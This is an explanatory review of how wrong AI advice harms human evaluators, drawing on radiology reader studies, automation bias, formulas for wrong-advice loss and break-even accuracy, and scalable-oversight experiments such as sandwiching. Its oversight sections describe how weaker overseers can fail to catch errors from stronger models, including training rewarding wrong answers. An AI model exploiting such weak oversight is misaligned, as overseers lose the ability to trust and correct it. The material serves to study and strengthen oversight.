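# Evaluator expertise and the harm done by wrong AI advice

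## Wrong advice, reader studies and weaker overseers

When an AI system helps a person judge a case and its answer is wrong, the person may adopt the error and do worse than they would have without help. Medical researchers study this problem in doctors who use software to read scans and tissue slides. AI safety researchers study a similar problem in the people and AI models that check the work of other AI models. In both settings, the evaluator is the person or model that makes the final judgement, and the assistant is the AI system whose answer the evaluator sees first.

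Radiologists describe and sort what they find on a mammogram using BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. A BI-RADS category is not a diagnosis, as *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, explains, but it strongly affects what happens to the patient next. Category 2 means a benign finding, while category 4 means a suspicious one and usually leads to a biopsy. A junior radiologist might lean towards 4, the correct category, while the software shows 2, and have to choose without knowing which is right. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues staged this kind of choice in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), using suggestions that only purportedly came from an AI system.

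If the radiologist enters 2, the patient may go home without the biopsy. But the radiologist might have chosen 2 without the software, so researchers cannot tell from a single case how the software affected the choice. They need many cases and a comparison.

### Reader studies

In a reader study, doctors interpret medical images for a set task and record a judgement that researchers can score, such as the likelihood that a disease is present. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* contrasts this with a survey of whether doctors like a piece of software, which may be unrelated to how well they read images. The usual design has many readers and many cases, so that the result may hold for other readers and patients. Readers interpret the images alone in one arm and with the AI's output in the other.

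FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US regulator's guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, describes a sequential design, in which the reader first judges alone and then immediately sees the AI's output. In a crossover design, the reader instead has the AI's output throughout one session and reads without it in another. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers do not remember the cases. The sequential design gives a first and a final answer from the same person within minutes, which is very useful for tracing the effect of advice. However, a reader who has just committed to a category may defend it harder than one who saw the software's category from the start.

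Scoring also needs an answer key, which medical researchers call the reference standard. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the key came from pathology for the cancers and two years of normal follow-up for the other women. When no such test can give the answer, a panel of independent experts often supplies the key. *G4 & the balanced metric family* specifies that these experts stay separate from the readers.

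Researchers can use the key to sort the cases by whether the AI was right. They need to do this because a single average combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. Suppose a reader judges 100 cases, and the AI is right on 90 of them and wrong on 10. Alone, the reader gets 72 of the 90 and 8 of the 10 right, for a total of 80. With the AI, the reader gets 86 of the 90 and 3 of the 10 right, for a total of 89. Average accuracy rises by nine percentage points, even though the reader gets five fewer cases right when the advice is wrong.

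Measuring how often readers agree with the AI cannot replace this split. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people who always agree with a very accurate system will score well without weighing any of its advice. They use a stricter concept, appropriate reliance, which requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Questionnaires about trust do not measure it either, since someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Sánchez (2026) similarly argues in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a model's accuracy does not show that doctors reason more accurately when they use it, so researchers should measure doctors both with and without the AI.

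Accurate software may make too few errors for a study to compare groups of readers. A system that errs once in twenty cases produces about two errors in a set of forty. Some experimenters therefore write the wrong suggestions themselves. This gives them as many errors as they need, but invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than a real system's. Reader studies also differ from clinical practice. Readers often see only the images, without the patient's history or other tests, and researchers often add extra cases of disease to the set. These choices make it easier to isolate the effect of the AI, but they make the results a poor guide to how often doctors err in a hospital.

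### Automation bias and not knowing the answer

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. The idea predates present-day AI and grew out of studies in aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong suggestion. Entering 2 because the software shows 2 would be an example. An omission error occurs when the machine fails to flag a problem and the person doesn't notice it, as would happen if the software were meant to mark suspicious spots, marked none, and the reader overlooked the lesion.

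But a radiologist can enter the wrong category next to a wrong suggestion without being biased by it. Some lesions are hard to classify, and a junior reader who would have chosen 2 with the software switched off has misjudged the lesion independently. The final answer looks the same whether or not the suggestion influenced the reader, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the reader would have answered alone.

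*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four outcomes based partly on this first answer. Over-reliance means switching away from a right answer after getting wrong advice, and correct self-reliance means keeping the right answer despite wrong advice. The other two outcomes are for people who start out wrong and get right advice, which they either take or reject. The scheme doesn't cover people who start out wrong and then get wrong advice, since they had no right answer to give up.

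Pathology researchers make the same distinction. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) counts automation bias only where an expert dropped a correct first judgement in favour of wrong AI output. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) looks at final diagnoses that matched a wrong AI prediction and separates cases that pathologists had got right unaided from cases they had already got wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the doctor's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision in clinical use. Without the initial decision, errors the doctor had already made can't be distinguished from deference to the AI.

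Even a switch from right to wrong does not prove bias. Suppose the junior radiologist was torn between 2 and 4, picked 4 more or less by chance, and knows that the software is right nine times out of ten. Switching to 2 is then sensible, although it does harm in the cases where the software is wrong. "Bias" fits better when the reader had good grounds for 4 but let the suggestion outweigh them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives such an example, in which a programmer accepts AI-generated code with a security hole despite having the knowledge to do otherwise.

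*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* gives three reasons a clinician may accept a wrong recommendation: it looks plausible, it saves effort, or it is hard to check independently. Accepting a recommendation to save effort is close to what Mosier and colleagues had in mind, and a more careful clinician could avoid it. Accepting one because it is hard to check is closer to ignorance, and telling people to be vigilant does little for someone who lacks the means to find the error.

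People who defer to an AI may defer to any second opinion. The design of *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* can separate deference to AI from deference in general. In double reading, a second radiologist judges each mammogram after a first reader has done so. The researchers replaced the first reader with an AI for some readings, and only sometimes disclosed whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist. If second readers treated the two differently only when they knew which it was, the label "AI" would explain the difference.

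### Overseeing assistants that know more

People who check the output of general-purpose AI models also have to choose between accepting and overruling it. An overseer is an evaluator who decides whether to accept what the assistant has produced. Some overseers work during deployment, like the programmer who approves generated code before it goes into a product. Others work during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of steering language models, people compare or rate outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind that rates well. A mistake during training can have wider effects than one during deployment. A radiologist who accepts a wrong category harms one patient, but an overseer who marks a wrong answer as right during training rewards the model for it, and the model may then produce more answers like it.

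This arrangement depends on overseers who can recognise a good output. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, even after the models reach and pass broadly human performance.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, say oversight is commonly pictured as a trusted but weaker judge, either a person or another model, evaluating a powerful model that nobody fully trusts. They see a possible problem with this, because people most want AI help where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need human judgement in those same areas to be confident in that help. They also suspect that overseers will start out expecting the model to be right, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to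 evaluate it. That expectation encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Unlike automation bias, it can occur without a machine, and even an overseer who reads every line carefully can give too much weight to the lines that support what they expected.

In a weak-to-strong setting, the overseer is less capable at the task than the assistant. The term describes a particular pair and task, so a senior radiologist may be a strong overseer of mammography software but a weak overseer of a model that writes database code. Oversight also takes time. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) discusses people who build software by describing it to a model in ordinary language. These users may lack expertise, and they may also lack the time to spell out what they want and check what they get.

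Weak-to-strong generalization is easy to confuse with this. In that research, as Recchia and colleagues describe it, developers fine-tune a strong model on labels from a weaker one and test whether the strong model ends up better than its supervisor. Even if it does, the weaker model may still be unable to tell whether a given output is right.

### Sandwiching

Testing a weak overseer requires someone who knows whether the overseer's verdict was correct. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model with whatever prompting, questioning or training they can devise, but without any help from experts, including material experts have already written. At the end, experts judge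 how well the non-experts did.

Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model was trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on debunked research and uninformed posts. A group of people with no medical training must get it to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or a textbook. They might ask each question in several ways and keep only the answers that stay the same and come with sensible evidence. A clinician could then judge whether this worked. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model that outperformed all human experts, except that here someone can catch their mistakes before anyone acts on them. Researchers hope to find methods that succeed at the first attempt, so that eventually no expert has to check.

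Nobody had tried Cotra's proposal when Bowman and colleagues took it up in 2022. As a proof of concept, they wanted to show that suitable tasks existed for the models of the day, and they deliberately used a very simple oversight method, a chat with the assistant. A task was suitable if careful people did badly on it alone but could do better by talking to the model. The candidates were multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialised subjects, and questions about stories of some 5,000 words, which participants could not finish reading within the five-minute limit. The researchers also loosened Cotra's design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer labels in place of experts.

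In that form, a sandwiching experiment looks a lot like a reader study, because people answer with and without an assistant and can't see the answer key. However, the comparison with simply deferring to the assistant matters more, because the assistant is better at the task than the participants. A participant who copied all its answers would improve considerably without overseeing anything. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether an oversight method does better than deference. As in radiology, sorting the cases by whether the model was right helps, because someone who copies the model gets every wrong-advice case wrong.

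Researchers still use sandwiching. Zhou and colleagues apply it to non-experts who steer coding models towards a professional specification for a website. The researchers derive the user's supposed wishes from real websites, so they can score how many of those wishes the finished specification meets. In much of the experiment, a language model plays the non-expert. Sandwiching cannot directly test oversight on a task where no expert, label or later outcome can provide an answer key. For such tasks, researchers have to extrapolate from tasks that have one.

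### Three open questions

Less skilled evaluators may not lose more accuracy than skilled ones when the assistant is wrong, because they get fewer cases right on their own and so have fewer right answers to lose.

If less experienced readers are harmed more by wrong advice, the reason could be the gap in skill between them and the assistant, or something else that often comes with inexperience, such as low confidence or a habit of following seniors. Only the skill gap explanation would apply directly to a highly experienced person, or a model, overseeing a much stronger assistant.

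Training might narrow the difference between weaker and stronger evaluators if it teaches them to recognise errors. A change in how readily they defer might also narrow it, although evaluators who defer less will also reject right answers that they could not have reached alone.

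## Defining the harm, the expertise and the gap

Wrong-advice loss is an evaluator's unaided accuracy minus their assisted accuracy, both measured on the cases the assistant gets wrong. An evaluator who gets 80% of those cases right alone and 30% with the assistant loses 50 percentage points. The matching gain is assisted accuracy minus unaided accuracy on the cases the assistant gets right.

### Loss, gain and break-even accuracy

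Let p be the assistant's accuracy, g the gain and l the loss. On a share p of the cases the advice is right and the evaluator's accuracy rises by g. On the remaining share, 1 − p, the advice is wrong and accuracy falls by l. The net effect on accuracy is therefore

p·g − (1 − p)·l

Take the reader described earlier, who judged 100 cases with an AI that was right on 90. With help, this reader went from 72 to 86 of those 90, a gain of 15.6 points, and from 8 to 3 of the other 10, a loss of 50 points. The net effect is 0.9 × 15.6 − 0.1 × 50, or 9 points. Setting the net effect to zero and solving for p gives the accuracy at which the assistant neither helps nor harms on average:

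break-even accuracy = l / (g + l)

For this reader, the break-even accuracy is 50 / 65.6, or about 76%. An assistant less accurate than that would do more harm than good, provided the reader responded to it in the same way. But someone who notices that the software errs a third of the time will probably follow it less, which shrinks both g and l. The formula is therefore most reliable near the accuracy at which researchers measured the gain and the loss.

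In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured the gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice in a laboratory experiment with 359 people. Participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes more thought. One group worked alone. The other could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting answer to the others. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The gain was therefore 25.2 points, the loss 14.3 points and the break-even accuracy about 36%. Even a chatbot right half the time would have raised average accuracy by about five points.

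The loss of 14.3 points is an average over everyone who had access to the chatbot, but people consulted it on only 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If access made no difference when people didn't consult it, the loss when they did was about 27 points. A study that shows everyone the advice can therefore report quite a different loss from one that lets people choose whether to consult it, even if the people in both are equally suggestible.

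*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, and the effects there are smaller. The paper mainly studies a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. It compares this procedure both with people who receive AI advice and with people working alone. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a gain of about 5.5 points from right advice and a loss of about 5.3 from wrong advice. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the net effect is a gain of about 3 points. Because the gain and loss are nearly equal, the break-even accuracy for the AI is 49%.

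An evaluator who passes the break-even point may still contribute nothing. The reader in the example scores 89% with help, while the AI alone scores 90%. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a stricter standard, comparing the team with the better of the human alone and the AI alone. They also point out that the usual definitions of reliance can conflict. A team that beats the human but not the AI seems to rely on the AI too little, yet most of its errors may come from accepting wrong advice, which researchers usually call relying on it too much. The reader in the example fits both descriptions, because 7 of the 11 remaining errors are on cases where the AI was wrong, yet copying the AI every time would have given a higher score.

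The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, although in screening a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy. Guo and colleagues therefore work with payoffs, and g and l can stand for average payoffs gained and lost instead of points of accuracy.

Researchers must also decide what counts as wrong advice. In one of the ten datasets, ChatGPT fact-checked 40 news headlines, half of them true, and was unsure about 65% of the true ones. Following the original researchers, Berger and colleagues scored "unsure" as incorrect, so about 19 of the 40 answers counted as wrong, and at least 13 of those were admissions of uncertainty. Readers probably respond differently to an admission of uncertainty than to a confident error, so a loss averaged over both describes neither very well.

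### Experts have more to lose

Berger and colleagues also built a simple model of advice-taking, which shows how the loss depends on skill. They assume that people and the AI err independently and that people reconsider only when the AI contradicts them. Let u be the evaluator's unaided accuracy and f the share of right answers that the evaluator gives up when the AI contradicts them. On cases where the AI is wrong, the loss is then

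l = u·f

If a novice gets 50% of these cases right alone, an expert gets 90% right, and both give up 30% of their right answers, the novice loses 15 percentage points and the expert loses 27. The expert is no more suggestible but has more right answers to give up. Novices lose more points than experts only if they give up a large enough share of their right answers to make up for having fewer.

By contrast, the gain from right advice equals (1 − u) multiplied by the share of wrong answers that the evaluator corrects after seeing it, so novices have more room to improve. This alone can produce the common finding that AI helps junior readers most, and that finding does not show how they respond when the AI is wrong.

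When a task has more than two possible answers, such as classifying a scan, a radiologist might start with the wrong category, see a different wrong category on the screen, reconsider and choose the right one. Raees and Papangelis include this combination in their table of outcomes, and one of the schemes they review calls it "beneficial under-reliance". Wrong-advice loss subtracts these corrections from the right answers that people abandon, so a small net loss could in principle hide a lot of switching in both directions.

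### The missing baseline

A study without unaided readings can still compare cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, and the difference often looks dramatic. But it is not the loss. Assisted accuracy on AI-right cases is unaided accuracy on those cases plus the gain. Assisted accuracy on AI-wrong cases is unaided accuracy on those cases minus the loss. Subtracting one from the other gives

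gain + loss + (unaided accuracy on AI-right cases − unaided accuracy on AI-wrong cases)

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, chance decided which puzzles came with a wrong answer, so the difference in parentheses is close to zero. Even so, the contrast between right and wrong advice is 39.5 points and the loss is only 14.3, because most of the contrast is the benefit of good advice.

With a real AI system, the difference in parentheses is probably positive, because cases that AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. The independent tie-breakers in Berger and colleagues' procedure give some idea of how strong this overlap is. They answered only the cases where a first person and the AI disagreed. They chose the right answer 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. They hadn't seen any AI advice, so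 automation bias can't explain their errors on the cases the AI got wrong.

The missing baseline matters most when researchers compare groups with different skills. Dratsch and colleagues found that when the suggested category was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 19.8% of mammograms right and very experienced ones got 45.5%. Whether the wrong suggestions harmed the inexperienced radiologists more depends on how accurate each group would have been without suggestions. The study's abstract compares right suggestions with wrong ones, but doesn't give accuracy without suggestions.

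Suppose, using invented figures, that novices would have got 45% of these mammograms right unaided and experts 75%. Then novices lost 25.2 points and experts lost 29.5, so wrong advice harmed the experts more. If novices would instead have got 60% right unaided, with the experts' figure unchanged, the same assisted results would mean that novices lost 40.2 points, far more than the experts' 29.5.

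With wrong suggestions, the experts scored 25.7 points higher than the novices. The wrong suggestions therefore hurt novices more if the experts' lead without any suggestions would have been smaller than that, and hurt experts more if it would have been larger. A lead of 25.7 points is large, and few groups of radiologists may differ so much. But the comparison requires the lead on these particular mammograms, which can be measured only by having both groups read them without suggestions.

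Figures on how often people follow wrong advice have the same problem. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers agreed with the AI on 70% of the findings it missed and 76% of its false alarms. The 70% includes cases where readers would have missed the finding without the AI. According to Raees and Papangelis, 10 of the 22 studies in their review define over-reliance without considering the person's first answer, so someone who was wrong both before and after the advice counts as over-relying on it.

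Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence did better on the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. These people would probably have done better on the same puzzles without a chatbot, so the result doesn't show that wrong advice harmed them less. To show that, the analysis would have to compare them with equally intelligent people in the group that worked alone.

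Some comparisons don't need a baseline of unaided accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with AI advice that was right on 75% of the listings, and nobody worked unaided. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. When the overall verdict was wrong, people who saw only that verdict were right 41.9% of the time, and people who saw all three were right 35.8% of the time. Participants were assigned to the displays at random, so both groups would have done about equally well alone. The extra verdicts therefore increased the loss from wrong advice by about six points, whatever its total size. Comparing novices with experts does require the baseline, because researchers do not assign expertise at random and the two groups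 differ in unaided accuracy by definition.

### Moderation and the choice of scale

A moderator is a variable that changes the size of an effect. If expertise moderates the effect of wrong advice, novices and experts have different losses. Statisticians test for this with an interaction, which in the simplest case is the novices' loss minus the experts' loss, a difference between two differences.

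A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another don't show that the groups differ. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, three surgeons each classified 50 X-rays by the maturity of the patient's skeleton, with and without AI. One junior surgeon got seven more X-rays right with the AI, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.039). The other junior surgeon got five more right, which was not significant (p = 0.125). A difference of two X-rays is too small to show that the AI works for only one of them, yet researchers sometimes draw the same conclusion about juniors and seniors from this kind of comparison.

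*Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* properly tests whether the effect of AI assistance depends on the reader's experience. The estimated interaction between the two was −0.43 (p = 0.03), meaning that the AI improved junior readers' accuracy more than senior readers'. However, this estimate combines right and wrong advice, so juniors could gain more on average and still lose more when the AI is wrong. To test whether the harm from wrong advice depends on experience, a study would have to use only the cases where the AI was wrong, or add the correctness of the advice as a third term in the interaction.

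Even with a baseline and a formal test, whether wrong advice harms experts or novices more can depend on the scale. Suppose that wrong advice lowers experts' accuracy from 80% to 60% and novices' from 50% to 30%. Both groups lose 20 percentage points, so there is no interaction on that scale. But novices lose a larger share of their right answers, two fifths compared with a quarter for experts. Experts lose more in odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Their odds fall from 4 to 1.5, a factor of 2.7, while novices' odds fall from 1 to 0.43, a factor of 2.3.

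This is a practical problem because logistic regression, the most common model for right-or-wrong answers, uses log-odds. A researcher who reads a table of percentages and one who reads the model's interaction term can disagree without either having made a mistake. Measures of reliance differ in the same way. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that one widely used framework reports the proportion of cases in which people switch or keep their answers, while another uses odds ratios.

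The invented baselines for the mammography example show how much can turn on this.

| Group and assumed unaided accuracy | Assisted accuracy on AI-wrong cases | Loss in points | Share of right answers lost | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, 45% | 19.8% | 25.2 | 56% | 3.3 |
| Novices, 60% | 19.8% | 40.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Experts, 75% | 45.5% | 29.5 | 39% | 3.6 |

If novices start at 60%, they lose more than experts on all three measures. If they start at 45%, they lose less than experts in points and slightly less in odds, but a larger share of their starting level.

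If novices and experts start at the same accuracy and novices end up lower, novices have lost more on every scale. The same is true of a group that starts higher and ends lower than the other, such as one that falls from 80% to 40% while the other falls from 70% to 50%. Groups with different skills rarely show either pattern, because the more skilled group tends to both start and finish higher.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants and difficult questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. They measured harm directly by comparing participants who had AI with participants who did not, and those with AI were correct about a third as often. A ratio like this can be hard to interpret on its own, because it could mean a fall from 60% to 20%, a loss of 40 percentage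 points, or from 9% to 3%, a loss of 6. Participants could also decline to answer, and those with AI hardly ever did, so part of what changed was their willingness to answer at all. Because the AI's advice was never right, the experiments cannot be used to estimate the gain from right advice or how accurate the AI would have to be for that gain to offset the harm.

A further complication is that odds ratios depend on what else is in the model. The raw percentages in Shaw and Nave's experiment imply that wrong advice multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.54. Their model, which allows for differences between people and between puzzles, gives 0.37 for the same answers.

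Percentage points are the most useful scale for a hospital, because they show how many extra errors to expect per hundred patients. The share of right answers lost is closer to what people mean by being easily led. Neither scale is correct in general, so researchers should choose one before they see the data. They should also publish each group's unaided and assisted accuracies so that readers can calculate the other scales.

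### What "experienced" can mean

Studies often sort doctors by seniority, meaning job title or years in practice, but the cutoff between junior and senior varies. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, counts fewer than five years as low experience, five to nine as medium and ten or more as high. A lung nodule study by Hsu and colleagues put readers with 5, 10 and 25 years of experience in one senior group. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis that includes Hsu's study, found the definitions of "junior" so inconsistent that it could not reliably compare juniors with seniors.

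Seniority is also an imperfect guide to skill. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, unaided accuracy was 75.8% for junior residents, 76.1% for senior residents and 82.3% for consultants. Despite their extra training, the senior residents were practically no better than the juniors at this task, and they detected slightly fewer of the cancers. If the two groups of residents reacted differently to wrong advice, skill could hardly be the reason. The consultants' lead over the junior residents, 6.5 points, is also far below the 25.7 points in the worked example. This weakly suggests that novices may lose more after all, but the evidence comes from a different task and covers all the cases in the set.

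Measured skill means unaided accuracy on the task. Berger and colleagues used it to divide people in five of their datasets into low, middle and high performers. It avoids arguments about job titles, but it needs enough cases to be reliable. Using the same scores both to sort people and as their baseline can also lead to regression to the mean, in which people who scored badly partly through bad luck do better the next time, with or without AI. Measuring skill on a separate set of cases prevents this.

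Confidence is also distinct from skill. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people decide whether to rely on a model partly by how likely they think it is to be right and how likely they think they are. But these beliefs can be very inaccurate, and the AI can change them. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues found that confidence nearly doubled among people who were right a third as often. If researchers used confidence to measure skill, they would misclassify confident novices and hesitant experts, and might misclassify anyone who rated their confidence after using the AI.

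The expertise gap is the assistant's accuracy minus the evaluator's unaided accuracy on the same kind of case. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time has a gap of 15 percentage points with an assistant that is right 95% of the time, and a gap of −5 points with one that is right 75% of the time. The gap therefore depends on both the evaluator and the assistant, whereas seniority, skill and confidence describe the evaluator alone.

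### Separating skill from the gap

Most reader studies test one AI system on several groups of readers. In the spine study, three surgeons with 10, 5 and 3 years of experience had unaided accuracies of 86%, 78% and 72%. They all used the same AI, so whatever its accuracy was, the gap was 8 points wider for the second surgeon than for the first, and 14 points wider for the third. The less experienced a surgeon was, the lower their unaided accuracy and the wider their gap. With the AI, they scored 88%, 88% and 86%. The two junior surgeons improved more, which might be due to their inexperience, their lower skill or the AI's bigger lead over them, but we couldn't determine which from these data, however we analyzed them.

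Testing more surgeons would help to separate seniority from skill, because some senior surgeons are mediocre and some junior ones are excellent. But it would not separate skill from the gap, because each extra point of skill reduces the gap by exactly one point as long as the AI's accuracy stays the same.

The difference matters for oversight because a highly skilled overseer stays fairly safe with a much stronger assistant only if absolute skill protects people, rather than the size of the gap. To test this, researchers have to vary the assistant's accuracy as well as the evaluators' skill. The table gives the gaps for two groups of evaluators, each working with two assistants.

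| | Assistant right 75% of the time | Assistant right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators right 60% of the time | 15 points | 35 points |
| Evaluators right 80% of the time | −5 points | 15 points |

If only absolute skill matters, the evaluators who score 80% should lose the same amount with either assistant. If only the gap matters, these evaluators should lose as much with the strong assistant as the weaker evaluators do with the weak one, because the gap is 15 points in both cases.

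Even this design cannot separate skill, assistant accuracy and the gap as three independent causes, since any two of them determine the third. It can show whether an extra point of assistant accuracy has the same effect on harm as one point less of evaluator skill. If it does, the gap alone is enough to describe the effect. If only skill makes a difference, absolute skill matters rather than the gap. Results in between are quite likely, and would mean that neither account is right on its own.

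Existing studies contain parts of this design. The datasets that Berger and colleagues collected vary widely in how accurate the people and the AI were. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine scored 51% against the AI's 87%. In another, on book reviews, they scored 88% against 84%. But the tasks, participants and displays also differ, so comparing datasets cannot isolate the effect of the gap. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) keeps the task constant. Its participants judged which colour was more common in a field of moving dots, with help from a randomly assigned assistant that was either 66% or 55% accurate. But the 55% assistant also gave confidence ratings that separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, because the study was testing whether such ratings could make up for lower accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently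 Wrong?* (2026), the assistant was randomly set to argue for the right answer on all four introductory questions or on none of them. This varies the assistant's record on those questions as much as possible, but the participants were all psychology undergraduates, and the study did not set out to compare levels of expertise.

How researchers vary the assistant's accuracy also affects what they learn. They could write the advice themselves, giving everyone the same wrong suggestions and changing only how often the assistant is right on the other cases. Any difference in the loss would then come from the assistant's track record. They could instead compare a weaker and a stronger real system. The stronger system would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot. This comparison is more realistic for oversight of advanced AI, but it mixes the effect of a good record with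 the effect of subtler mistakes. Measuring how well people do without advice on the cases each system gets wrong would at least show whether those cases were harder.

### The minimum design

To show how expertise changes the harm, a study needs unaided answers to the same cases. The colonoscopy experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, one of those that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, is a good model for this. Twenty-one endoscopists, ten experts and eleven non-experts, diagnosed 504 video clips without advice, then diagnosed the same clips with it at least two weeks later. The AI was right on 79% of the clips, so each doctor saw about a hundred on which it was wrong, though that count includes clips on which it gave no definite diagnosis. With a hundred cases, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 5 points in either direction, compared with about 14 points for the twelve wrong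 suggestions in the mammography experiment.

To separate skill from the gap, the study must also cross evaluators of different measured skill with assistants of different accuracy, as in the table above. This is informative only if the evaluators vary enough in skill. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they mostly don't, since 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers.

Finally, the study needs enough people to detect an interaction, and clinical research struggles most with this requirement. Many of the studies in the systematic review of cancer radiology had only one reader in one of their experience groups. With one expert, a study cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of that particular person, however many scans the expert reads. Slightly larger groups may not be enough either. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms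 on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers correctly cleared 81% of healthy patients without AI and 66% with it, but even this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

With 240 participants, the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 3.7 points. An interaction compares two effects, each estimated from half of the participants, so it would have to be about 7.4 points to be detected as reliably. Detecting an interaction of 3.7 points that reliably would take roughly four times as many people, or 960. These figures are for accuracy on all 16 listings that each person judged, but an analysis of wrong-advice loss could use only the listings that came with wrong advice, about four per person.

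No hospital can supply 960 radiologists, but clinical researchers can reduce the number they need by having each reader judge many cases where the AI is wrong and serve as their own baseline, which removes much of the variation between people. They can also simulate the planned analysis on pilot data before recruiting anyone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* set its target of 400 participants across eight groups this way. If the simulation shows that the study could detect only an implausibly large interaction with the available readers, it can still estimate the loss for its readers as a whole, but a non-significant difference between novices and experts would not be evidence that expertise makes no difference.

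## What clinical reader studies found

Much of the evidence that wrong AI advice does the most harm to inexperienced doctors comes from experiments that compared right suggestions with wrong ones and included no readings done without AI. Several other studies included such readings, and their results are less consistent. In a study of 140 radiologists, neither experience nor skill predicted who would benefit from AI.

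### Right suggestions against wrong ones

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 27 radiologists first read ten mammograms for which every suggestion was correct, which gave them some reason to trust the supposed AI. They then read 40 more, 12 of them with a wrong suggested category. Experience made little difference when the suggestion was correct, with inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists choosing the correct category for 79.7%, 81.3% and 82.3% of the mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Moderately experienced radiologists did only five percentage points better than inexperienced ones, so if experience was protective, most of the protection appeared in the very experienced group.

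Inexperienced radiologists were 59.9 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones, and very experienced radiologists were 36.8 points less accurate. The abstract doesn't give accuracy without suggestions, so some of the 23-point difference between the groups may be because right suggestions helped inexperienced radiologists more, not because wrong ones harmed them more.

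The researchers also scored how strongly readers leaned towards suggestions that were too high. Inexperienced readers averaged 4.0 on this measure of bias, statistically significantly more than moderately experienced readers (2.4) and very experienced readers (1.2). A category that is too high tends to cause unnecessary tests, so this result concerns false alarms rather than missed cancers. In RSNA's press release, Dratsch called it surprising that wrong suggestions affected even highly experienced radiologists.

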